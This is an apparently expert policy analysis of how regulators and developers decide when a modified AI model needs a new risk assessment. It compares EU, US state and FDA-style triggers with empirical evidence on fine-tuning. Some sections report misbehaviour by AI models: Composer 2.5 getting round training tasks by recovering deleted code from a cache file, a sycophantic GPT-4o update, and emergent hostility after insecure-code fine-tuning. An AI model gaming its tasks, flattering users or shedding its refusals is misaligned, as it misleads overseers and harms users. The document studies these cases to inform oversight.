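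To make the test more predictable, Schnurr recommends that the AI Office publish criteria, worked examples, and lists of changes that do and don't normally qualify. He also wants it to distinguish between changes to the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards and human oversight. One example to follow is the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate cybersecurity law. Under that guidance, a company considers whether an update creates new ways to attack a product, or makes a known attack more likely or more harmful. These would be good questions to ask about changes to an AI model too.

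Schnurr warns against reading "substantial" so broadly that companies stop improving their products, and thinks routine updates should normally be exempt. To stop small updates from adding up unnoticed, he suggests that the AI Office consider a periodic check on their combined effect. The American method of comparing every update with the last assessed version seems better, because a company can catch the update that takes the combined effect too far before releasing it, while a periodic check might find the problem months later.

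The Code and EU product guidance (as summarised by CERRE) both let a company reuse earlier work on anything a change doesn't affect. This makes a broad trigger less burdensome, although it is hard to tell which parts of a neural network's behaviour fine-tuning hasn't changed.

### Models with no single purpose

The American and European tests both depend on intended purpose, which makes them hard to apply to general-purpose models. A heart monitor has one main job, and its maker can describe how well it does that job with a few numbers. A chatbot may both write software and answer medical questions, so its developer can't easily say which aspects of its performance are essential, or when a new use goes beyond its purpose. CERRE adds that a general-purpose system usually has no initial conformity assessment to serve as a baseline.

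General-purpose models also change more often than AI medical devices. Device makers generally lock the algorithm once a regulator has authorised it, according to *AEGIS*, a paper on overseeing medical AI. The Future Society says the leading general-purpose models went through hundreds of updates in 2024.

Planning changes in advance is harder as well. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that anyone will soon be able to put limits on how fine-tuning changes a model, because the effect depends on data the provider hasn't seen yet. Providers generally can't be sure of anticipating what a deep learning model will learn from new data. The same problem affects attempts to edit a model's knowledge or make it forget something, so even a change meant to remove a danger can have unexpected effects.

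The best reply is that a change plan can work without predicting how the model will behave. The maker of the intensive care software doesn't know exactly what retraining will do to it, but decides in advance what test the retrained software must pass before anyone uses it on patients. If the software fails, the maker can't release it under the plan. The problem that Pacchiardi and colleagues describe remains unsolved, but it matters less because the protection comes from testing after the change.

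A provider of a general-purpose model could write a similar plan to retrain the model every month on customer service conversations, with no new tools and no increase in inference compute. Each new version could skip a full reassessment only if it scored at most two percentage points higher on a hacking test than the last fully assessed version and still refused at least 98% of a fixed set of dangerous requests. If the hacking score rose by one point a month, the third update would need a full reassessment. The test would need enough questions to measure a two-point difference reliably, and the provider would have to keep those questions out of the training data.

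A model with systemic risk has no single intended purpose to serve as a baseline, but its provider can compare a modified version with the written justification that the Code of Practice requires. The comparison would be with a list of possible harms instead of a list of uses, which is closer to what a safety regulator cares about.

This reply works best for dangers that the provider already knows how to test. The plan for customer service training might have missed the GPT-4o problem, since neither of its conditions measures flattery. New abilities are also a problem, because users of a chatbot can use them whether or not the developer advertises them. In the American example, by contrast, the intensive care software needs a new application because its maker wants to advertise that the software can predict instability. A plan for a general-purpose model would therefore need to end automatically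 when the provider discovers a dangerous ability that the plan didn't cover.

Someone independent should also approve the conditions before the provider starts using them. Otherwise the provider could choose tests that its updates are sure to pass. The FDA can approve such conditions for medical devices because it already reviews each application and knows roughly what good performance looks like. An AI regulator would need people with similar experience in assessing dangerous capabilities, and such people are scarce.

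### A definition left to developers

California takes a different approach in SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. The law covers developers of "frontier" models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report and state how far outside evaluators took part.

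The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but these large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. A developer could use any of the triggers discussed so far, or a mixture of them. It can be fined for not following its own framework, so its definition has some force.

Developers understand their models better than legislators do, so they are better placed to define a substantial modification and to revise the definition as the technology changes. Outsiders can also read and compare the definitions. But a developer that writes a narrow definition has fewer reports to publish and is less likely to break its own rule. The law also requires a developer only to publish a report after a substantial modification, which is a weaker duty than repeating the whole risk assessment. The developer has to summarise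 the assessments it carried out under its framework, which largely determines how thorough they are.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which also regulate large frontier developers, take effect at the start of 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, which could let an outsider check a developer's judgements about its own modifications.

### Sorting updates into tiers

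The Future Society proposes a middle course between judging every update afresh and leaving the definition to developers. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, published the essay on its website but doesn't necessarily share its views. The proposal sorts updates into three tiers:

| Kind of update | Treatment | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expands capabilities, adds features or brings the model to new platforms | Comprehensive risk assessment | Longer answers, web search, a new phone app |
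| Makes minor improvements or changes tools for developers | Simplified assessment or none | Small performance gains |
| Improves safety | Encouragement | Stronger safeguards |

The Future Society assessed 143 updates that Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI announced between October 2023 and January 2025. It judged that 61.1% of them could increase systemic risk, while only 4.8% concentrated on safety and security. Updated models were on average 10.2% more accurate on graduate-level questions than at release, and 32.3% more accurate on mathematical reasoning. These gains are good evidence that updates can matter as much as new releases. The 61.1% figure is weaker evidence of danger, because The Future Society counted updates that could raise the risk without measuring whether they did.

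If 61.1% of the 143 updates needed a comprehensive assessment, the five companies would have to do about 87 in 16 months, or roughly one a month each, enough to keep their evaluators busy almost all year. Some of those assessments would be hard to justify. Launching an existing chatbot as a phone app may bring in many new users, but it probably doesn't change how well the model can help someone make a weapon. The company could quickly judge which risks the app affects and retest only those.

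The proposal also treats safety improvements very differently from the FDA, which generally requires a new application for a change meant to make a device significantly safer. Encouraging safety updates avoids delays that lead developers to postpone repairs. However, a developer may be wrong that an update improves safety. For instance, training a model to refuse one kind of request could make it more helpful with another. The FDA's treatment of cybersecurity patches is a sensible compromise. The maker can normally release a patch without a new application, but only after checking that it has no other effect on the device.

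## The case for reviewing on a schedule, or reviewing the company

Under all the triggers discussed so far, a model is fully reassessed when a change to it is large enough or of the right kind. Some regulators and scholars would instead have developers review their models at fixed intervals, or would place duties on the whole company, so that less depends on deciding how big a change has to be.

One reason to review on a schedule is that the line between two versions of a model is largely a matter of naming. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, it kept July's name, but it could just as easily have chosen a new one. A rule triggered by new versions might also never apply to a model that keeps learning from its users, whereas a rule requiring review every six months would still apply.

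Risk can also rise when the provider hasn't changed the model. Suppose a provider assesses a model in January and makes no changes afterward. By June, users have found prompts that get around its safeguards, and an outside programmer has released free software that helps it finish hacking tasks it used to leave incomplete. The January assessment is now out of date.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), compares drugs with banking. A drug's maker can't normally make it suddenly riskier once it has left the factory, whereas a bank can turn a safe financial product into a dangerous one overnight if its internal processes fail. Ball and Ramakrishnan think widely used AI systems are more like the bank's products, because their safety depends on what the company keeps doing.

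### One model from the first training run onwards

The European Commission has also largely stopped separating one version of a provider's model from the next. It treats a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run, which builds general capabilities from a large amount of data. Everything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, is part of the same lifecycle. The one-third rule never applies to this work, even if the provider uses more compute for post-training than for the original run.

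Providers of models with systemic risk have a separate duty to assess and reduce that risk continuously throughout the model's lifecycle. The Commission suggests combining ongoing measures with more thorough ones "at regular intervals and before key decisions", but it doesn't say how long the intervals should be.

A provider's later training of its own model counts towards the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk. If a provider trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later adds 2 × 10^24, the total passes 10^25, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and take on the systemic-risk duties. An outside firm that added the same training would not have to.

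The Code of Practice requires a full assessment before a model goes on the market. Under the broad lifecycle, every later version counts as the same model, so a literal reading of the Code could require this assessment only once per pre-training run. A company could then sell improved versions for several years after a single pre-release assessment, unless the Code's rule about material changes or its schedule required another. Developers may not read the Code this way, since OpenAI published a new safety report even for the August update to Sol.

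### Six months for the model, twelve for the company

Samwald and colleagues include two time-based requirements in the Code. The first is that a provider must send the AI Office an updated report on each of its most capable models on the market at least every six months, based on a new run of the full process. The report also describes in general terms how the provider plans to develop the model over the next six months, which gives the AI Office some warning of what may change before the next report.

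A provider can skip the six-month update in three cases:

- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed since the last report.
- The provider will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model passes the "similarly safe or safer" test for every risk the provider has identified.

The exception for unchanged models weakens scheduled review where the argument for it is strongest. In the January example, the provider might say that its model hadn't changed and skip the update. The AI Office could reply that the free software had changed the model's affordances, and the Code's material-change rule also covers new uses and integrations. But both the reply and the rule depend on somebody noticing what outsiders are doing. A scheduled review doesn't, so a stronger rule would require at least a short check on unchanged models too.

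The second scheduled review covers the company's safety framework, the document that sets out how it assesses and reduces risk. At least every 12 months after releasing a model, the company must examine whether its procedures suit the way it builds models now and expects to build them over the next year. It must also record where it failed to follow the framework, and why. It must carry out the review sooner if it has reason to think that the framework, or its compliance with it, has been materially undermined. This review could reveal that the company's tests no longer work for any of its models, which a review of one update might miss.

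Developers have also set time limits for themselves. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's scaling policy of October 2024 called for a comprehensive assessment after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Both companies have since revised these documents. The limits mixed calendar and change triggers, since they were based on months of work on the model and would not have required a review of a model that nobody was improving.

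### An annual audit in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires frontier-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require no such audit, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

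The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's rules on frameworks and transparency, and examines its internal controls. The company must write a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model is "substantially modified", so an auditor could discover that the company ignored its own definition. But the law doesn't require the auditor to retest any model or judge whether the definition is sensible, so a company with a weak definition could pass every year.

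Illinois also requires these developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do this every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. This covers models that customers have never seen, which a rule about releases would miss.

### Regulating the company that builds the models

Ball and Ramakrishnan go further and argue that the company should be the main unit of regulation for the most advanced AI. Their example rule would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on developing general AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Lawmakers could choose a different sum or count only spending on compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such a threshold to need changing less often than one for models, because the leading companies change more slowly than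 their products.

Ball and Ramakrishnan have several objections to rules that apply to individual models. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that reasons before answering, beat many larger models at coding and mathematics, yet they think it almost certainly fell below the training compute threshold of 10^26 operations in California's SB 1047. Training compute is also hard to define. If a developer uses one model to write training data for another, someone has to decide whether that compute counts. The same question arises when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier checkpoint. American states could answer these questions differently, so the same model might be covered in one state and exempt in another.

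A threshold based on dangerous capabilities would avoid the arithmetic, but they think it would give companies a reason not to look for them. This is a serious problem while the public relies on developers for most of what it knows about the risks. A spending threshold doesn't create this incentive, because a company has the same duties whatever its test results.

In their best example, a company has a very capable autonomous agent that knows no dangerous, non-public biology, and a much weaker model that knows some. Each might pass its own assessment, but the pair could be dangerous if the agent could consult the weaker model. A trigger that compares each model with its own earlier version wouldn't detect this, because neither has changed, but a reviewer who looked at everything the company was running could.

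Some risks come from how a company operates rather than from its model's properties. A company might guard an important algorithm badly and let a foreign government steal it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Reassessing a model after each modification is poorly suited to finding either problem.

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous propensities it has found in its models, including those it is still training or has only stored, and on how it looked for them. Between reports, the company would disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new system.

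That last duty brings back much of the problem the schedule was meant to avoid, because someone still has to judge whether a gain is "substantial". They reply that detecting and measuring new capabilities is difficult under any law, but that a company-level law at least doesn't add a dispute over what counts as a new model. This is a real advantage over a rule that depends on new releases, but a smaller one over the Code's material-change rule, which already depends on whether the case for accepting the risk still holds, whatever the company calls the new version.

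Choosing to regulate the company also doesn't settle what the company must do. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention possible requirements ranging from simple transparency to the constant inspection that nuclear power plants face. A spending threshold could identify which companies owe full reassessments, but a regulator would still need a schedule or another trigger to decide when each reassessment is due.

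### Auditors by 31 December

The US government has adopted a voluntary version of the company-level approach. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point plan on internal controls and independent audits. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the plan as a continuation of self-regulation. In December the companies, with SpaceX listed in place of xAI, which it owns, agreed on dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

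These commitments avoid the question of which modifications matter, since the teams and auditors are supposed to monitor safety whatever the company releases. But the companies have promised only to hire the auditors. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that they set no date for the auditors to finish their work. ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, says in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that over two years all three leading developers retreated from their safety commitments or found ways around them. If that is right, an auditor who checks a company against its own promises offers limited protection, because the company can change the promises.

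### Eleven updates between two reviews

The obvious weakness of a fixed schedule is that models can change between reviews. The Future Society counted 143 updates from five companies over 16 months, or about 1.8 per company per month. At that rate, a company reviewed every six months would release about 11 updates between reviews. By The Future Society's estimate, six or seven of those could increase systemic risk.

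The table compares other review intervals, assuming that updates are spread evenly and each full assessment takes 20 working days. The wait is the time until the next review starts, so the results would arrive about four weeks after that.

| Time between reviews | Updates in between | Average wait for review | Assessment days per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 | 2 weeks | 240 |
| 3 months | 5 | 6 weeks | 80 |
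| 6 months | 11 | 3 months | 40 |
| 12 months | 21 | 6 months | 20 |

The count covers all of each company's products and includes changes as minor as a new phone app, so fewer updates would affect any one model. But even a few updates can bring large changes between scheduled reviews. If a six-month review period began with GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, the next review would be due in January 2027. By early December, OpenAI had updated Sol and released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Both Astra models are far better than Sol at breaking into networks, and a calendar rule alone would have allowed OpenAI to give customers access to them before any review was due.

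Supporters of scheduled review can reply that nobody proposes relying on a calendar alone. The European Commission wants thorough measures before key decisions as well as at intervals, and Ball and Ramakrishnan want major decisions disclosed between reports. The calendar then limits how long a mistake can last. If a company wrongly decides an update is harmless, a rule triggered only by changes might not prompt another review for years. A review every six months should reveal the mistake within about seven months, including testing time, provided the tests can detect it and no exception applies. It would also cover the combined effect of small updates that each looked harmless.

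### Firms below the line

A small downstream modifier mostly escapes company-level duties. The firm that fine-tunes a model on a hate-speech forum doesn't spend $1 billion a year on AI development or earn $500 million, so neither the Illinois audit nor the company-level rules that Ball and Ramakrishnan sketch would apply to it. The Code's review schedule applies only to signatories that provide models with systemic risk, and a modifier below the one-third threshold isn't normally a provider.

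Ball and Ramakrishnan defend a high threshold partly because regulators have little time and few technical experts, and should focus both on the companies with the most powerful models. A high threshold also spares start-ups the cost of compliance. They concede that it would be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and admit they have no very good answer for that case. If only a manageable number of firms had such models, a second set of company-level rules might cover them. Otherwise they favour investing heavily in making critical infrastructure more resistant to attack, and they worry that strict limits on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty.

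Another reply is that a review of the large company can take small modifiers into account. Its evaluators could fine-tune the model cheaply, as an outside firm might, and test whether the safeguards survive. This works fairly well when the company keeps the weights and customers fine-tune through its online service, because the company can restrict the service if a later review finds a problem. It works much less well for open-weight models. A review six months after release might show that a new fine-tuning method makes the model dangerous, but the company can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

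## Does the size of a change predict the change in risk?

A compute trigger works only if larger modifications tend to change a model's risk more than smaller ones. The European Commission (2025) expects a modification that uses a third of the original compute to change the model significantly. Hacker and Holweg think a much smaller one can do so. Published results can partly settle this disagreement. They are better evidence about capability than about risk, because most measure ordinary skills such as coding or legal research, and few measure how much a model helps with attacks.

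### Cheap training, large gains

Much of the early evidence against relying on size comes from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), which surveys techniques that developers use after the first large training run. The techniques had improved scores on different tests, so the survey converted the improvements into one unit, the "compute-equivalent gain". This is the enhanced model's effective compute divided by the compute used for the original training.

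For example, Toolformer fine-tuned a model with 6.7 billion parameters to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. The fine-tuned model beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. The gain was therefore equivalent to increasing the training compute more than 20-fold, but the fine-tuning used about 0.1% of the original compute.

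| Technique | Fine-tuning compute as a share of the original | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Training a solution-checker on feedback about each step | 0.001% | About 8 in mathematics, compared with a simpler checker |
| Teaching a model to answer questions with a web browser | 0.01% | More than 13 in question answering |
| Toolformer | 0.1% | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates |
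| Training on human examples and preferences (InstructGPT) | 0.31% | More than 3,900 in following instructions, none on many other language tests |
| Training on a larger model's explanations | 2.5% | About 10 on a range of tests |
| Training on carefully cleaned scientific text | 10% | About 5 on science and engineering tests, more than 67 in mathematics |

The technique in the last row used 10,000 times as much compute as the one in the first row, but its gain on science and engineering tests was smaller. The gain also depends heavily on the test, as the InstructGPT row shows. None of these modifications used close to a third of the original compute, so the EU's rule would not have covered any of them. A capability trigger would have covered most of them if the regulator had picked the right test, and a list that included new tools would have covered Toolformer and the browser.

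The size of a change still matters somewhat. Davidson and colleagues found that techniques with larger gains tended to cost more, either in fine-tuning or in running the model. They have little confidence in any single estimate because they ran no experiments and many of their figures are lower bounds from comparing an enhanced model with a bigger one.

Another argument for a high compute threshold is that the original assessment should already cover many of these gains. If a small fine-tune mostly draws out abilities the model already had, a tester who elicits the model's full capabilities, as the Code requires, will have measured those abilities before release. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) cites research suggesting that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. This is a serious argument, but it depends on testers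 anticipating techniques that may not exist yet. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, with protective measures starting before a model reaches the capability level considered dangerous.

Developers now use much more compute for reinforcement learning than the techniques in that survey required. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured the compute used to develop Olmo 3, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The larger model, with 32 billion parameters, took 1.12 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) before its developers split it into two variants. Finishing the variant that follows instructions took another 7,128 GPU-hours, or 0.6% of the initial amount. Finishing the variant that reasons at length took 96,561, or 8.6%, mostly because reinforcement learning made the model write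 very long attempts at each problem.

Reinforcement learning raised scores by 8 to 13 points on following instructions and by 5 to 6 points on complex reasoning, compared with the stage before it. An outside firm that achieved the same improvement this way would use only about a quarter of the compute that the one-third rule allows. GPU-hours are only a rough measure of compute here, because the chips that updated the weights were idle about three quarters of the time. Whether the improvement would meet a capability trigger depends on whether the regulator set the threshold at five points or ten.

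### What a third of the compute buys

A scaling law, an empirical formula that relates training compute to performance, gives a rough check on the Commission's expectation. The performance measure is test loss, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. In the version that Pistillo and Villalobos use,

new loss / old loss = (new compute / old compute)^(−0.15).

They treat a 2% fall in loss as the smallest that a developer could reliably detect. Achieving it takes about 14.4% more compute than the original model used (0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144). They round this up to 15% and propose that American rules count fine-tuning towards a model's total compute once it passes that level, in one run or several.

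Under the same formula, the Commission's threshold of adding a third more compute gives (4/3)^(−0.15) ≈ 0.958, so the loss should fall by 4.2%, about twice the smallest detectable drop of 2%. This supports the Commission's expectation that the change will be noticeable. It doesn't support treating smaller changes as safe, because the 2% figure depends on how much test results vary by chance and is unrelated to when extra ability becomes dangerous. The formula also describes more of the original, general training, whereas most modifiers train on something specific. Pistillo and Villalobos also show three families of models whose fine-tuning used less than 10% of the original compute and still had a significant effect, particularly on narrow tasks.

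At least one real modification has now far exceeded the Commission's threshold. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Users noticed references to Kimi and asked about them, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, then said that only about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base. Cursor had therefore added about three times the original compute, or about nine times the threshold.

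Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two phases: further training on data that was mostly code, and then reinforcement learning on realistic coding tasks. It compares the result with Kimi on three coding tests:

| Test | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, reported by Moonshot | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | not given | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
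| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

Robinson, whose post Dataconomy reproduces, said the extra compute was why the results were so different from Kimi's. The scores mostly support this, and they are the best evidence for the Commission's expectation. But the largest gain is on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions and which resembles the work it trained the model to do. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the gain is either 8.6 points or 0.7, depending on whose figure for Kimi is used. A capability trigger that relied on that test and Moonshot's figure would not have flagged a modification that used nine times the threshold amount of compute.

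The change would have triggered the one-third rule, but whether that led to a full risk assessment would depend on whether Kimi K2.5 counts as a model with systemic risk. A trigger based on a list of new tools and modalities might not have covered the change, because most of it was in the weights. Anyone judging the effect on safety should have seen a reason to reassess, since a model that gets much better at working with code may also get better at finding and exploiting flaws in it.

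Large training runs can also produce behaviour that nobody planned. While Cursor was training Composer 2, the model began leaving long reasoning in code comments and sometimes used no tools except the terminal. Cursor added rewards to discourage such behaviour. It later trained Composer 2.5 from the same Kimi checkpoint, and Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) reports that 85% of the total compute was Cursor's own. That is 5.7 times the original compute and 17 times the threshold.

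Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how the model got around some of its training tasks. In one, it was supposed to rewrite a deleted feature, but it found a leftover cache file, worked out the format and recovered part of the deleted code. Cursor noticed this with monitoring software. Moonshot, the original provider, could hardly have tested for such behavior in advance, which fits the Commission's argument that an original provider can't foresee what such a large modification will do.

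Cursor also ran a small experiment in which it gave three copies of another model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small, medium or large amount of further training on code. Each copy then went through the same short fine-tuning and the same reinforcement learning. The copies with lower loss after fine-tuning earned higher rewards during reinforcement learning. So more compute does seem to produce more capability when the base model, the method and the kind of data stay the same.

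During Composer 2's reinforcement learning, its average score and its best score over several attempts at the same problem both rose. If training had only made the model more consistent at things it could already do, the best score would have changed little. This weakens the argument that the original assessment covers the gains from fine-tuning, at least for very large runs.

### A 17-point fall for about $1,100

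The clearest comparison of a small modification with a large one comes from *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a project by Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London. The researchers modified Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, in stages. They first trained it on contrasting examples to align its values with their institution's, which took 210 GPU-hours, and called the result Snowdon. They then used 900 times as much compute to train it for legal, tax and journalistic work, producing Thomson.

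| | Original Qwen | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute added at this stage (FLOP) | – | 5.1 × 10^20 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| Average of 22 categories outside safety | 74.3 | 74.5 | 78.5 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 |
| Adversarial testing | 95.9 | 78.8 | 93.4 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 |

Higher scores are better. Adversarial testing measures how safely a model responds to prompts designed to make it misbehave.

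The small first stage had the effect the team wanted on political neutrality and hardly changed average capability, but it lowered the adversarial score by 17 points and the robustness score by 24. The far larger second stage raised capability and restored most of what the two safety scores had lost. A regulator who ranked the stages by compute would have put them in the right order for capability but the wrong order for safety.

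The first stage cost about $1,100 at the price per GPU-hour implied by the team's estimate for Thomson. Its compute was a 65th of the EU's lowest fallback threshold for modifiers, so the one-third rule would not have fired. A trigger based on average capability would not have fired either. A person judging the effect on safety would have had good reason to investigate, because the stage was meant to change the model's values. A calendar trigger would have fired only at the next review.

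The second stage shows how much the compute trigger depends on information about the original model. Thomson crosses the one-third line only if Qwen's training took less than 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Qwen uses 17 billion parameters for each token, so by the usual formula this limit corresponds to about 13.5 trillion training tokens, fewer than the 18 and 36 trillion in the Commission's examples. If Qwen was trained on as many tokens as in those examples, Thomson would fall below the one-third line, but a modifier that did the same training as Thomson and couldn't estimate Qwen's compute would be at 14 times the fallback line.

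Even the modifier's own compute can be hard to estimate. Chen and colleagues used the Commission's hardware method, and had to estimate chip utilisation at each stage from measurements on a smaller model. Assuming 30% utilisation throughout would have more than halved their total, a difference well outside the Commission's 30% margin.

They also put a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, through value re-alignment. Political neutrality rose from 78.5 to 91.5, while the adversarial score fell by only 1.5 points and robustness by 1.4. This Snowdon has a later version number, so the recipe may have changed. Still, someone who knew only the compute and aim of each re-alignment would probably not have guessed that one would badly weaken the model's defences and the other would barely affect them.

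### When the data matter more than the amount

Betley and colleagues found a more alarming side effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave none.

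They also trained a control model on data in which the requests said the insecure code was for a security class, and this model did not develop the hostile behaviour. The two modifications used the same method and about the same amount of data, so no measure of size could have distinguished them. Coding or biology tests would have been a poor way to find the problem, and neither model was given a new tool. Reviewing the training data might have prompted a reassessment, but few reviewers at the time would have expected insecure code to affect how a model talks about people.

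The flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 was also a change in what the model tended to do. OpenAI said afterwards that its automated tests and user trials had looked positive. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. The one-third rule would not have applied, whatever the size of the update, because OpenAI was modifying its own model. A capability trigger would also have missed the flattery. A trigger based on judgement might have caught it if OpenAI had given the testers' unease more weight than the positive results.

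Pacchiardi and colleagues offer a possible reason why compute predicts some effects better than others. Adding skills or knowledge to a model is much harder than removing them, so a modifier would need a lot of training to make a model much better at something difficult. If habits are also easier to remove than to add, a little training would be enough to damage the model's habit of refusing dangerous requests. Snowdon's results fit this, though one model is not enough to establish it. Damaging that habit would raise the risk even if the model learned nothing new, because people could use more of what it already knew.

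This also matters for capability triggers. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding a "propensity profile" to the capability profile they propose, but leave the details to future work. Until someone works them out, a regulator using capability profiles would need to add tests of refusals and resistance to attack.

### Compression leaves no training to count

Some modifications have no training compute at all. Pacchiardi and colleagues list which measures of size apply to each kind of change:

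| Modification | Money | Compute | Amount and variety of data | Other measures of strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Size of the update, number of parameters changed |
| Distillation | Yes | Yes | Yes | The same, plus features of the teacher model |
| Unlearning (making a model forget) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strength of the unlearning |
| Pruning | Yes | Yes | Depends on the method | Strength of the pruning |
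| Quantisation | No | No | No | Strength of the quantisation |

On this account, a compute trigger registers zero whether a developer stores each weight in eight bits or four. The only measure that works for quantisation is its strength, such as the number of bits per weight, which has no equivalent for fine-tuning. To cover every row, a regulator would need several thresholds and a way to decide which settings were equally serious.

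The other measures can also be misleading. Full fine-tuning may change every parameter by a tiny amount, while LoRA can have a large effect by training far fewer parameters with less compute. Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that it is hard to link any of these measures to a change in behaviour without knowing which algorithm the developer used.

Quantisation and pruning usually make a model less capable, so it would be reasonable to treat them as low risk by default. But a compressed model is cheaper to run, so the same money buys more attempts at a difficult task, and compression might damage a model's refusals more than its skills. A capability trigger that counted only gains would miss both effects, though a quick test of refusals after compression would catch the second.

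### Long training in a harmless subject

The opposite error is to demand a full reassessment of a large modification that adds little risk. A law firm might train a model for months on contracts and tax rulings, using more than a third of the compute that went into the original model, without making it any better at hacking or biology.

Training a model on a safe subject doesn't guarantee a safe result. Thomson's developers trained it mainly for professional work. Its coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9 and its mathematics score from 94.9 to 94.0, which suggests that the training did not make it better at hacking. But its score on general tasks that require using tools rose from 85.5 to 89.1, and its score on long documents rose from 53.0 to 75.3. Chen and colleagues had not initially expected improvements outside the subjects they were targeting. A model that is better at working through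 long tasks with tools could be better at many things, including some harmful ones.

Nearly all of the improvement on long documents had already appeared in Snowdon, which scored 74.6. So a $1,100 modification intended to change the model's values also produced one of the largest capability gains in the project. The gain was not visible in the average of 22 categories because other scores fell.

A needless reassessment of a run like Thomson's would be annoying but affordable. The final training took three weeks and cost less than $450,000 in GPU time, while the whole development effort cost about $40 million. Testing would have delayed the launch by at least four weeks, longer than the final training took, but it would not have made the project impractical. The same testing could make a $1,100 modification impractical. False alarms above a high compute threshold are therefore a minor problem,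 and it is harder to find the few dangerous changes among the many small ones.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose an experiment to find out which measures of a modification predict its effects. It has five steps, which researchers would repeat for each method of modification:

1. Choose the measures that describe the modification, such as compute, amount of data or bits per weight.
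2. Design a set of experiments that vary these measures systematically.
3. Apply the experiments to several models.
4. Measure how far each modified model's capability profile has moved from the original's.
5. If one measure, or a combination, predicts the movement well enough, set a threshold on it that corresponds to the threshold for the profile.

For quantisation, they suggest compressing three small language models to eight, six and four bits and testing each version. They acknowledge that nobody could test every possible modification this way, and advise regulators to start with the most popular: supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with LoRA, distillation, and quantisation.

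Cursor's experiment with three amounts of training resembles the first three steps, but it used one model and one kind of data, and measured coding rewards instead of a broad profile. Chen and colleagues tested two models much more broadly, but their large and small modifications also differed in method and data, so their results don't show the effect of compute alone.

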